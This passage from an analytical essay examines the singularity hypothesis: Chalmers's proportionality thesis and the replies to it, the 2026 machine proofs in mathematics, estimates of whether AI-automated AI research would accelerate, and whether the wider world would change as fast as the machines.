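For the third premise, Chalmers assumes a "proportionality thesis", which says that if a machine is more intelligent than its designer by some amount, it can design a successor that is more intelligent again by at least as much. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent after 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each generation, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5, the machines never get more than about 21 percent above the starting point. Chalmers expects the gains not to shrink, because small differences between designers seem to produce large differences in what they design. His example is Alan Turing, who came up with the computer,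 while an average person would have come up with nothing important. That is one anecdote about people, and measurements of how much AI progress depends on the ability of researchers would be much stronger evidence.

### The replies to Chalmers

The philosopher Thorstad lists Good, Chalmers, Bostrom and the AI researcher Stuart Russell as defenders of the singularity hypothesis, and says that a "nontrivial minority" of AI researchers endorse it. Other philosophers were unimpressed. Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk and complained, in an article for the technology-ethics institute IEET, that Chalmers refused to define his three levels and gave no reasons for his steps. The published paper defines the levels and gives reasons for the steps, so the complaint applies only to the talk.

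A journal then printed 26 responses to the paper. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) counted about fifteen that were sympathetic to the idea of a singularity and about seven that rejected it outright. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that he needs only a small extension, enough to get from AI to AI+, and that he expects more intelligent machines to find new methods after that. Igor Aleksander, another AI researcher, argued that designing something more intelligent than a human would take complete knowledge of how human minds work, a requirement similar to Good's. Chalmers replied that machine learning and artificial evolution might reach high intelligence by a route quite unlike ours. The AI systems of 2026 support him on this point, since their developers built them without a complete understanding of the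 human mind.

Chalmers was disappointed that none of the responses focused on the proportionality thesis, which he thinks may decide the matter. The best challenge to it came from a teacher in one of his audiences, who suggested a parallel argument. Suppose people train a "superteacher", who teaches better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow.

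Hardly anyone would expect a teaching explosion, in which teachers keep producing better teachers. Chalmers suggests that ordinary training may never produce a superteacher, that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and that the human brain limits how far the process can go. Machine design may not have these problems, but Good's wording alone can't establish that, because the same wording could be used to argue for a teaching explosion.

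### How a human-level program could improve

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, gave reasons specific to software for expecting rapid progress. The simplest is that the same program runs faster on better hardware. If processor speed doubled every 18 months, as he assumed, an AI's thinking speed would too, without anyone improving its design. It would take 15 years to become about a thousand times faster, and 30 years to become a million times faster, the ratio in Vinge's example of the prisoner. A developer might get some of this speedup sooner by paying for more chips, but either way the result is only weak superhumanity.

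Developers can also run many copies of a program. It takes more than twenty years to raise and educate one human researcher, but once developers have trained a program, the number of copies depends mainly on the supply of chips. A thousand copies of a competent researcher could do a great deal of work, though none of them would be a better thinker than the original. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence similarly excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not single intellects, and they are worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation.

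Speed and numbers together could still make an AI formidable. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, a speed-up of about 158 million times. He thinks this being would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog. He offers the example as a fallback in case better designs turn out to be impossible. In Vinge's terms, it would still be weak superhumanity, because a human could have had each of the being's thoughts.

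A third kind of improvement is shared learning. Bostrom noted that if one AI becomes excellent in a field, others can immediately reach the same standard by loading its program or its network weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, which human experts cannot do for their students. He was less sure that anyone could combine the best parts of several AIs in one system, because that would depend on how developers had built them. If it worked, a single machine might match the best human chemist, lawyer and programmer, and so have a wider range than any person without exceeding the best specialist in any field. This case falls somewhere between Vinge's two categories, though Vinge regarded the ability to copy and merge parts of a mind as a feature of strong superhumanity.

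The clearest route to strong superhumanity is better design, which means changing the program or its training so that it can produce ideas the old version would not have produced however fast it ran. Nobody can guarantee this kind of improvement in advance.

### Why should an equal machine do better than we have?

Max More, one of the commentators at the 1998 symposium, attacked the assumption that superintelligence would follow human-level AI "quickly and almost automatically". He had no doubt that someone would eventually build human-level AI, and he granted that weak superhumanity would probably follow easily, because engineers could speed the machine up. But he used Vinge's example of a dog to argue that speed would not be enough, since a very fast dog still couldn't play chess, solve differential equations or read one of Vinge's novels.

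More added that a very fast human-level mind would still have a human's limited imagination and difficulty with long chains of reasoning. It would have to run experiments, wait for the results, and get help from slower minds. He thought a few such machines would make little difference to the world, and that millions of them working together would bring some impressively fast improvements but no radical break.

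He then asked why these machines should be any good at raising intelligence, even if they chose to work on it. Cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not used it to make people smarter. A fast machine can do more thinking than one person, but so can a research community that divides the work. More concluded that faster thinking would not make a major difference "without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence", and that enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

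Vinge did not answer this directly, but part of the answer is that software is easier to experiment on than a brain. People's scores on intelligence tests have risen by about three points a decade, as Chalmers mentions in his reply, but nobody achieved this by redesigning the brain. A scientist who tried to do so couldn't copy the brain or restore it from a backup, and would wait decades to see how an altered child turned out. A developer can copy an AI, change the copy, test it and delete it if it is worse. Calling an AI "editable code" overstates this advantage, because most of the knowledge in a neural network is stored in its weights. Engineers can't simply read and correct these by hand, but they can change how they train the network and compare the results.

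A deeper problem with More's comparison is that humans have done little to raise human intelligence but a great deal to raise machine intelligence. By the time a human-level machine exists, people will have brought computers from simple arithmetic to that point. To reach superhuman machines, people only need to continue that work, with the new machine's help, so the machine does not have to succeed at something humans have failed at. More would need a reason for this progress to stop at the human level, and his argument doesn't include one.

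The dog is a poor guide here for a similar reason. It can't do the clever rewiring that Vinge thought might help it, because it can't understand what a brain is. A machine that matches humans in every field, including AI research, can understand whatever its makers understood when they built it. Fundamentally better ideas may not be necessary. Vinge imagined that the researchers who made the breakthrough might be as surprised as anyone, protesting, "We were just tweaking some parameters...."

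More's point that experiments take time still holds, and reaching human level does not in itself make the next improvement easy. His estimate also overlaps with that of Chalmers, whose "soon after" allows decades for each step. They disagree mainly about whether the outcome should be called a singularity. On either view, AGI could exist for many years before anyone built a machine that surpassed the best humans. Bostrom was also cautious about dates, and in a 2008 postscript he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 percent.

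### Whether there is a human level to pass through

In all these arguments, intelligence is a single scale with humans at one point on it. But machines have overtaken people one skill at a time, and calculators were far better at arithmetic decades before any machine could hold a conversation. If this continues, there may never be a machine that is about as good as a human at everything, because by the time a machine's weakest ability reaches human level, its strongest ones will be far above it.

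Chalmers considered the objection that intelligence is not a single thing, and rebuilt his argument so that it did not depend on intelligence being one. The new version requires an ability, G, such that people can create systems with more G than they have, and an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with still more G. Programming might qualify. The argument also requires that some other ability that matters to people, H, rises when G rises far enough. If these conditions hold, both G and H explode.

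This version of the argument does not depend on AI reaching human level. A machine could start the process while it was worse than a child at understanding a film, provided it was good enough at designing AI. Chalmers notes that in his original argument, too, the path to superintelligence could in principle begin with a self-improving system well below the human level, though he doubts that such systems exist. But the new version's conclusion is also weaker. An explosion in programming ability would produce Vinge's Singularity only if the other abilities improved too, and Chalmers calls the strength of the links between abilities "a substantive open question". He thinks scientific ability is a better candidate for such a link than happiness, for example.

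### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics now offers a test of how far machines can exceed people in a demanding field. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came on September 8, 2026, with the results fully written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, called it "an incredible accomplishment". Hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described progress he had made with Levent Alpöge, building on a programme that two other mathematicians had begun.

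In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine article reporting that the company released 377 results that month and that most came from a single prompt.

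A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. The hypothesis is a statement from 1859 about the zeros of a certain function. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that it gives the best possible bound on how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude and released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean community issued a statement of "full confidence" in the proof, quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

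These results largely answer the worry that machines trained on human work would stall at the level of the best humans. Mathematicians had searched for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years without finding one, so Claude had none to imitate.

It is harder to say whether Claude was thinking better than a human or just doing more. Alpöge's own letter gives some evidence.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he started from ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to the right counterpart of that setting, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He singles out one of Claude's suggestions, about how long a certain chain of constructions should be, as enough to make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs. That suggestion sounds highly insightful.

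The proof's length, however, suggests the stamina one would expect from weak superhumanity. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take someone writing ten pages a day 68 years. But the length may not have been essential. Five days later there was a version of only 76,000 lines, which the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof probably took both speed and insight, and it also took months of work by a human expert.

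Models of the same generation are much less impressive outside mathematics. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released eleven weeks before the Riemann proof, did far worse on office work than on mathematics, and users could rely on it only for fairly short tasks. Astra and the Riemann proof come from different companies, so they are better evidence about the field as a whole than about any one model.

Mowshowitz also reports that Claude, when asked how likely an effort like Alpöge's was to succeed within 40 days, said 0.05 percent and called anything above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated. Claude later recognised that its biggest mistake was missing the hint in the question that the proof might already exist. The forecast shows that Claude's judgement of its own abilities was poor, but it is weak evidence that Claude is worse than people at such forecasts, since human forecasters on the site Metaculus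 were still expecting a proof around 2035.

In mathematics, unlike most work, a computer can check the answer. A model can try thousands of approaches, and Lean will reject every faulty proof. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he says includes making better AI. If he is right, the ability that Chalmers calls G is among those most likely to become superhuman early. Much of AI research does produce measurable results, but choosing which experiments to run is closer to the kind of judgement that no program can check.

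This unevenness narrows the gap between human-level and superhuman machines but does not close it. A system that matched an educated adult's memory and reliability would already be far better than any adult at mathematics when it qualified as AGI. But it would still fall short of the minds Vinge described as long as the best people were better at running a company, judging a witness or writing a novel.

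## Whether AI research done by AI would keep speeding up

AI research could be one of the first fields in which machines surpass people, and it is also the field in which better machines most directly help to build even better ones. AI systems would find improvements to AI software, which would make the systems more capable or cheaper to run, and they would then find more improvements. Good's intelligence explosion is a loop of this kind. But Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* explains that a positive feedback loop produces accelerating growth only under certain conditions.

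### A worked example

Suppose AI does all the research on AI software and the number of chips stays the same. After 12 months, the software's efficiency has doubled, meaning that the same chips can run twice as many equally good AI researchers. Twice as much research now gets done every month, so how long the second doubling takes depends on how much harder it is than the first.

If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, and the workforce doubles each time, the second doubling takes 9 months, the third takes 6.75, and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the last. If each needs twice as much research, every doubling takes the same time. If each needs three times as much, progress slows down even though AI does all the work and its workforce keeps doubling.

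| Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Length of the first four doublings, in months | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12, 9, 6.75, 5.1 | 1.71 |
| 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 1 |
| 3 times | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | 0.63 |

The last column gives the returns parameter, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort means all the research done so far, so 200 people working for one year count as much as 100 people working for two. In the top row, cumulative effort grows 1.5-fold with each doubling of software efficiency, so efficiency doubles 1.71 times for each doubling of effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

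In the top row, the doublings take 48 months in total, so mathematically software becomes infinitely efficient after four years. But the twentieth doubling would have to take about a day and a half, and training a leading AI model from scratch takes about three months. Any given task also needs some minimum amount of computing. Davidson and Houlden (2025) point out in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that no software will ever make a basic calculator perform like a top human expert. Their model therefore reduces r as software approaches its limit, until r reaches zero and progress stops.

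Yudkowsky (2013) asked an older form of this question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which was how much extra thinking an AI would gain by using its thinking to improve its hardware and algorithms. He called this the return on cognitive reinvestment and illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The key number for a reactor is k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

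The doubling was that slow only because 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on how long each cycle takes as well as how much it adds.

Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns grow only with the logarithm of the effort, and millions of artificial copies of John von Neumann achieve little more than one would. In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually raises the growth rate of the world economy. In an "intelligence explosion", an AI improves itself quickly without waiting for new chip factories. He found the third plausible partly because evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed to reach *Homo erectus*.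 But natural selection and machine learning differ so much that this is weak evidence about r, and Yudkowsky presented the size of the returns as an open problem.

### Hanson's objection

At the 1998 symposium, Hanson raised the main difficulty, arguing that improvements get harder because people make the easiest ones first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, so additional years of schooling eventually add less. Better computers had been making chip engineers more productive for decades, yet Moore's Law had not sped up, because their design problems had become harder too. Hanson thought that people who believed in an intelligence explosion were instead imagining an engineer that repeatedly redesigns itself to be 1 percent smarter. If the first redesign takes a month and the job never gets harder, infinitely many redesigns fit into 101 months.

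He also argued that a gain in speed is not a gain in the growth rate. Suppose faster minds make some kinds of work cheaper, so that an economy growing at 3 percent a year jumps from 100 to 120. The next year it reaches 123.6, so it is permanently larger but still growing at 3 percent.

This is correct for a one-time gain, but in the worked example each gain enlarges the workforce that produces the next one, so the gains repeat. Whether they also speed up depends on how quickly the problems get harder, and Hanson had no measurement of that for AI. His example of chip engineers is a poor test of this loop. Companies had to find, train and pay each new engineer, so the number of engineers did not double every time the number of transistors on a chip did.

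### Thorstad's five arguments

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad argues against a stronger claim than Vinge's. The claim is that self-improving AI will keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than the average human. He first argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, which its defenders have to supply. To show how extraordinary the claim can be, he cites a 2014 model by Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

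In Bostrom's model, an AI's rate of improvement is the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of doing so, which he calls recalcitrance. If the AI supplies the effort and the difficulty is inversely proportional to the AI's power, then its growth rate is proportional to the square of its power, and its power over time follows a hyperbola. According to *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, Bostrom justified the assumption that difficulty falls by pointing to past progress in hardware and software, and Thorstad replies that the record suggests the difficulty has been rising.

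Thorstad's second argument is that research gets harder as the easier discoveries are made. He compares it to fishing in a pond where the fish that are easiest to catch go first. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. He says AI researchers would face the same difficulty because it lies in the problem rather than the researcher.

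Thorstad is probably right that AI research will keep getting harder, but the worked example shows that it could still speed up. The 18-fold fall in research productivity for computer chips, which he also cites, is consistent with this. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Each doubling therefore needed only about 1.14 times as much research as the one before, which corresponds to an r of about 5. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) also gives an estimate of about 5, based on data on computing power per dollar. If better chips had automatically supplied more chip researchers, an r of 5 would have been more than enough for a runaway.

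His third argument is that a single bottleneck can slow a whole process. If engineers make nine-tenths of an algorithm's steps instantaneous but can't speed up the rest, the algorithm runs at most ten times faster. His fourth argument is about physical limits. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if too much power goes through them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These hardware limits don't directly stop a loop that improves only software, although software has its own limits. Bottlenecks are a more serious problem for such a loop, because its researchers need computing power to test their ideas.

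Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources that go into it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather forecasts and predictions of how proteins fold. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

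The game ratings are weaker evidence than they look. Chess uses the Elo scale, on which every 400 points of advantage multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the opponent's by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in that ratio. The feedback loop depends on how much research a better AI gets done, which neither Elo ratings nor transistor counts measure.

Thorstad also objects to Chalmers's use of Turing to defend the claim that a better designer will produce a proportionately better design. Turing worked at the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so his success doesn't show that returns would stay high through many rounds of improvement.

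But Thorstad concedes that falling research productivity may not seriously threaten a process that takes AI "a hop, skip or jump beyond current knowledge". Vinge's Singularity requires minds greater than human, and a system that already matched the best human researchers might need only a few jumps to get there. *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to recent sceptics co-written by Tom Davidson of Forethought, builds on this point by separating a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. It argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety.

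### How large is r?

The best data come from Epoch AI, which compared the growth in research effort with improvements in efficiency in several areas of AI. Davidson and colleagues report that its estimates of r range from 0.8 to 3.5. Davidson and Houlden start from the estimate with the best data, about 1.4 for computer vision, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They then make five adjustments to get from this figure to the one they need:

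- A more efficient training method also lets developers train a more capable model on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden count this as doubling the return, which raises r to 2.8.
- Developers also improve models after the main training run, for example by fine-tuning them or giving them better tools. This raises r to about 4.
- Researchers have had more computing power for experiments every year, but in this scenario the supply stops growing. This lowers r to about 3.
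- Some past discoveries were easy because researchers were the first to work with larger machines. An estimate by OpenAI that partly allows for this found efficiency doubling every 16 months, where Epoch AI had found 9. This lowers r to 1.7.
- Returns will probably get worse as software approaches its limits, which lowers r to 1.2 by 2030.

Their final range is 0.4 to 3.6. They estimate about a 60 percent chance that progress would speed up after full automation, at least at first.

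Only the starting figure and the two doubling times come directly from measurements of AI efficiency, and the rest is largely judgement. The first adjustment matters most, because without it the other four steps would bring r down to about 0.6 and progress would slow. Davidson and Houlden based this adjustment on small machine learning experiments, which suggested a factor of about 1.7, and on studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, similarly describes the evidence as mixed, but finds it plausible that the returns are high enough for software alone to produce hyperbolic growth.

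Another difficulty is that the figures describe human researchers, while the loop would consist of copies of an AI. In the comments on *Rebooting the singularity*, one reader objected that two people bring different ideas and training to a project, whereas a second copy of an AI is a clone. The poster replied that if a company could duplicate an imaginary star researcher called Ava, the copies could retrain and work on different problems, while each new person it hired instead would tend to be less talented than the last. The reader agreed about the first few copies but thought that a large company of Avas would be a "groupthink factory", with her blind spots built into everything it did.

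Davidson and Houlden's model includes a penalty for adding researchers who work in parallel. A company with 30 times as many researchers gets only as much done as if it had about 8 times as many and none of them duplicated work. But that penalty is based on human researchers, and it may be too small for copies of an AI that share every bias. Developers could reduce the problem by training several different models.

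### Whether computing power would be the limit

Researchers test new algorithms by running them, and large tests use many chips. If AI multiplied a company's research labor by a thousand while the number of chips stayed the same, most of the new AI researchers might spend their time waiting for chips to run their tests.

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson consider both this problem and the months it takes to train an AI system from scratch. They think AI could overcome both. Better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient, so each improvement would let researchers run more tests on the same chips and finish training sooner. Davidson and Houlden add that the most important experiments are close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs have grown along with companies' computing power, so companies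 have not been able to run more of these experiments, yet progress has continued.

The dispute is over what economists call the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Davidson and Houlden assume that it is 1, which means a company can always make up for a lack of chips with enough extra research labour, though each addition helps less. If the elasticity is below 1, progress has a ceiling that no amount of research labour can raise. Suppose a company has 900 times as much research labour but the same chips as before, and the two count equally in its research. Research would go 30 times faster with an elasticity of 1, before any penalty for researchers getting in each other's way, but less than twice as fast with an elasticity of one half.

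Nobody has observed a research company with 900 times the usual labour, so both sides rely on indirect evidence. Davidson and Houlden collected several estimates of the effect of replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times faster, which multiplies labour by 900. Five AI researchers surveyed about this scenario gave estimates of the total speed-up ranging from 2 to 20 times, and Davidson and Houlden convert the average to a tenfold speed-up in software progress. When the same researchers estimated each source of the gain separately, the result was 28-fold. In interviews for AI 2027, a widely read forecast, researchers said that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow their work by only 40 percent, from which the forecasters derived a 21-fold speed-up. Davidson and Houlden's own model gives a 15-fold speed-up, but they chose 8-fold as their estimate,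 with a range of 2 to 32.

These figures come mostly from people guessing about a situation far outside their experience. According to Davidson and Houlden, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are more pessimistic and doubt that a software explosion would last beyond one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress.

In a statement about Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, Anthropic estimated that its overall progress would double only if its employees became about 40 times as productive, ten times the fourfold gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is very sceptical of this estimate and guesses that making researchers work 5 times faster would be enough. A model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, suggests they would need to work about 8 times faster.

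Which of these numbers is right could decide whether the loop accelerates. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of AI progress comes from software and half from more computing power, so software progress has to triple for overall progress to double. In their model that requires researchers to be 9 times faster, close to the AI Futures Project's figure. If tripling software progress took a 40-fold gain, extra labour would add much less than they assume, and their central estimate of r would fall from 1.2 to about 0.7. This is a rough calculation, and Anthropic may have meant something looser by "productivity" than pure speed. But someone can accept most of Forethought's reasoning and still expect AI-run research to slow down after an initial jump.

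### How large an explosion would be

Davidson and Houlden ran their model many times with values drawn from their ranges. Each run starts when AI can do all the research at an AI company, with 30 fast systems in place of each employee. These systems would match the company's average researcher but might lack other human skills, so they could exist before AGI. The model also assumes that nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe or understand what the AIs have done.

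Davidson and Houlden's model gives about a 60 percent chance that at least three years' worth of AI progress at the recent pace would happen in one year, and about a 20 percent chance that at least ten years' worth would. Thirty years' worth in one year would take efficiency gains of about 30 orders of magnitude, or a completely new approach to AI. They call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

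With the central values, most of this speed comes from the initial jump and very little from acceleration. Each doubling takes only about 3 percent less time than the one before, and r falls below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limits. If research ran 8 times faster for a year without accelerating, it would produce eight years of software progress, which counts as four years of overall progress. The central forecast is therefore closer to Hanson's one-time gain than the word "explosion" suggests. Acceleration matters much more in the runs that produce ten years of progress, which need high returns and distant limits.

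Three years of progress could still make an enormous difference. About three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and ChatGPT from o3, OpenAI's reasoning model of 2025. Davidson and Houlden also use estimates by Ryan Greenblatt to describe what six years of progress might bring. A company that began with 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times faster than a human, would end with 30 million thinking 120 times faster. The gap in ability between each AI and the top human expert would be about three times the gap between the top expert and a typical expert. Because these AIs would think better as well as faster, they would have at least a modest form of what Vinge called strong superhumanity.

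The distance to the limits is the least certain number in the model. A human brain does about 10^24 calculations while a person grows up and learns a profession. If developers need 10^28 to train an AI researcher, their methods are 10,000 times (4 orders of magnitude) less efficient than human learning. Human learning could be more efficient too, since people hear and see relatively little in a lifetime, most of it has nothing to do with their work, and teachers could often explain things better. Davidson and Houlden add up guesses about such factors and arrive at a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. In a comment on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of them agreed that the range should be much wider, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

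### Three loops with different delays

If software alone can't sustain the acceleration, hardware might. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI could improve software, design better chips, or run the robots that build chip factories and mine the materials for them. The table gives their estimates, which they call very rough and which ignore regulation and conflict.

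| What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone would accelerate | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | 65% | 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 5 orders of magnitude on Earth |

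The loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest. In the third loop, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, as long as they don't run out of materials. If the robots also make any improvement to their own design, output more than doubles. But this loop can't begin until machines can do the physical work.

Davidson and colleagues expect the loops to start in the order shown in the table and to add to one another, which gives three types of intelligence explosion. A software explosion needs only the first loop. An AI-technology explosion needs the first two, and they estimate a 75 percent chance that these two together would accelerate. A full-stack explosion needs all three, and they put the chance at 90 percent. In one scenario they find plausible, software quickly improves about a thousandfold and then stalls, and progress picks up again later as chips and factories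 catch up.

An AGI that could do everything a person can do at a computer could in principle run the first two loops, but the third would also need capable robots, which many recent definitions of AGI leave out. An AGI without such robots might improve quickly for a while and then have to wait for people to build factories.

These delays also count against the most abrupt transition Vinge allowed for, a hard takeoff lasting less than 100 hours. Davidson and colleagues consider a transition of minutes, hours or days very unlikely now, because computing power is limited and a new AI model takes months to train. When they modeled the transition using very aggressive values, it still lasted for months.

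### What Anthropic has measured

AI progress sped up recently, but the feedback loop was probably not the cause, because people still did nearly all the research at the time. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

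In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways to track how much AI research is done by AI. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that, by the company's estimate, Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, and people still supervised the work.

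How much Claude speeds up research depends on how much work is left for people. If the 26 percent is a share of working time, and Claude does its part instantly while people do the rest at their old pace, research goes only 1.35 times faster, for the reason Thorstad gives in his argument about bottlenecks. At 50 percent it would go twice as fast, and at 90 percent ten times. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to check what it does. In either case, most of the acceleration would come late, when very little human work remained, so a modest effect in 2026 is weak evidence against a large one later.

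AI is further along at writing code than at deciding what to work on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, but says there is still a gap between today's AI and a system that could design its own successor. The company's most senior staff decide which problems are worth working on. Claude is improving at choosing the next step in a research session, which is still much easier than choosing a year's research programme. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment at difficult points in real sessions, where Claude's choice matched the human researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

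AI's overall effect on the pace of AI research was still fairly small in the summer of 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate is that full automation would speed up software progress eightfold.

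None of these measurements gives a value for r. Estimating r requires knowing how much research effort, human and AI, a company put in and how much more efficient its software became as a result. Anthropic's proposed measurements cover AI's share of the research, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides up its computing power, but not gains in efficiency. In November 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a review based on unusually good access to the company. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Much of that evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it.

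## Whether the wider world would change as fast as the machines

An AI company could speed up its own research enormously while farms, hospitals and building sites carried on much as before. Vinge instead expected superhuman minds to transform the rest of the world very quickly, though he did not make this part of the definition of the Singularity. At the 1998 symposium, Max More distinguished the step from human-level to superhuman AI from a second assumption, that once a superhuman mind exists, everything will change within hours, days or at most a few weeks. He thought this second assumption came more easily to computer scientists than to economists.

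More supposed, for the sake of argument, that such a mind appeared suddenly. Like the fast human-level minds he had discussed, it would depend on slower minds. To do anything large, it would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines. Unless advanced robots or nanotechnology already existed, it would also have to wait for people to build things. He therefore expected "a Surge, not a Singularity."

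His evidence was that businesses had used computers for decades but only recently become noticeably more productive, as they reorganised their work around the machines. This did turn out to be a surge, since on Gordon's figures American productivity growth nearly doubled in the decade after 1994 and then fell below its earlier level.

Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, made a similar objection in mathematical language. He wrote that "a simple resistive term" can remove any singularity, and that such a term always exists because nothing works perfectly. In the hyperbolic equation dx/dt = a·x², for example, x reaches infinity at a finite date. Subtracting a term for friction gives

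dx/dt = a·x² − b·x³

While x is small, the friction hardly matters and growth accelerates as before. But growth stops when x reaches a/b, however large a is. If friction instead rises only in proportion to x, the equation becomes dx/dt = a·x² − b·x, and x still goes to infinity if it starts above b/a. The result depends on whether the obstacles grow faster than the ability to overcome them. Benford mentioned glitches, power failures and "outraged humanity", but gave no reason to think they would grow that fast.

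Benford also thought that most people would take no part in a singularity, and that the few who did would still depend on everyone else for physical necessities. Vinge replied that some barriers that seem immutable might just be human misconceptions. He thought superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on the people who stayed behind. He expected new technology to be so much better, and so easy to install, that even the owners of expensive older systems would have to adopt it.

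This answer works only if the new infrastructure can be built quickly. Someone has to build the first robot-run mines and chip factories with ordinary equipment, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that new chip factories take years.

Vinge supported his view that the change would be fast mostly by repeating his argument that minds able to run faster simulations make faster progress. Hanson objected that progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, although human brains had not become faster. He added that computers had become enormously faster over the following century, yet progress had barely sped up. Hal Finney replied that computers might have little effect until they passed some threshold, because their total power was still small. Finney may be right, but then nobody could test Vinge's claim until the threshold was near.

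### The arithmetic of a slow step

Suppose that a project takes ten years. People spend nine of them on design and analysis, and one on a trial that they cannot hurry. If AI makes the design and analysis instant, the project takes one year, so it goes ten times faster. In general, if AI makes a share p of the work k times faster and the rest keeps its old speed, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

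1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

When the share p becomes instant, this is simply 1/(1 − p).

| Share of the work that becomes instant | New length of a ten-year project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 years | 2 times |
| 90% | 1 year | 10 times |
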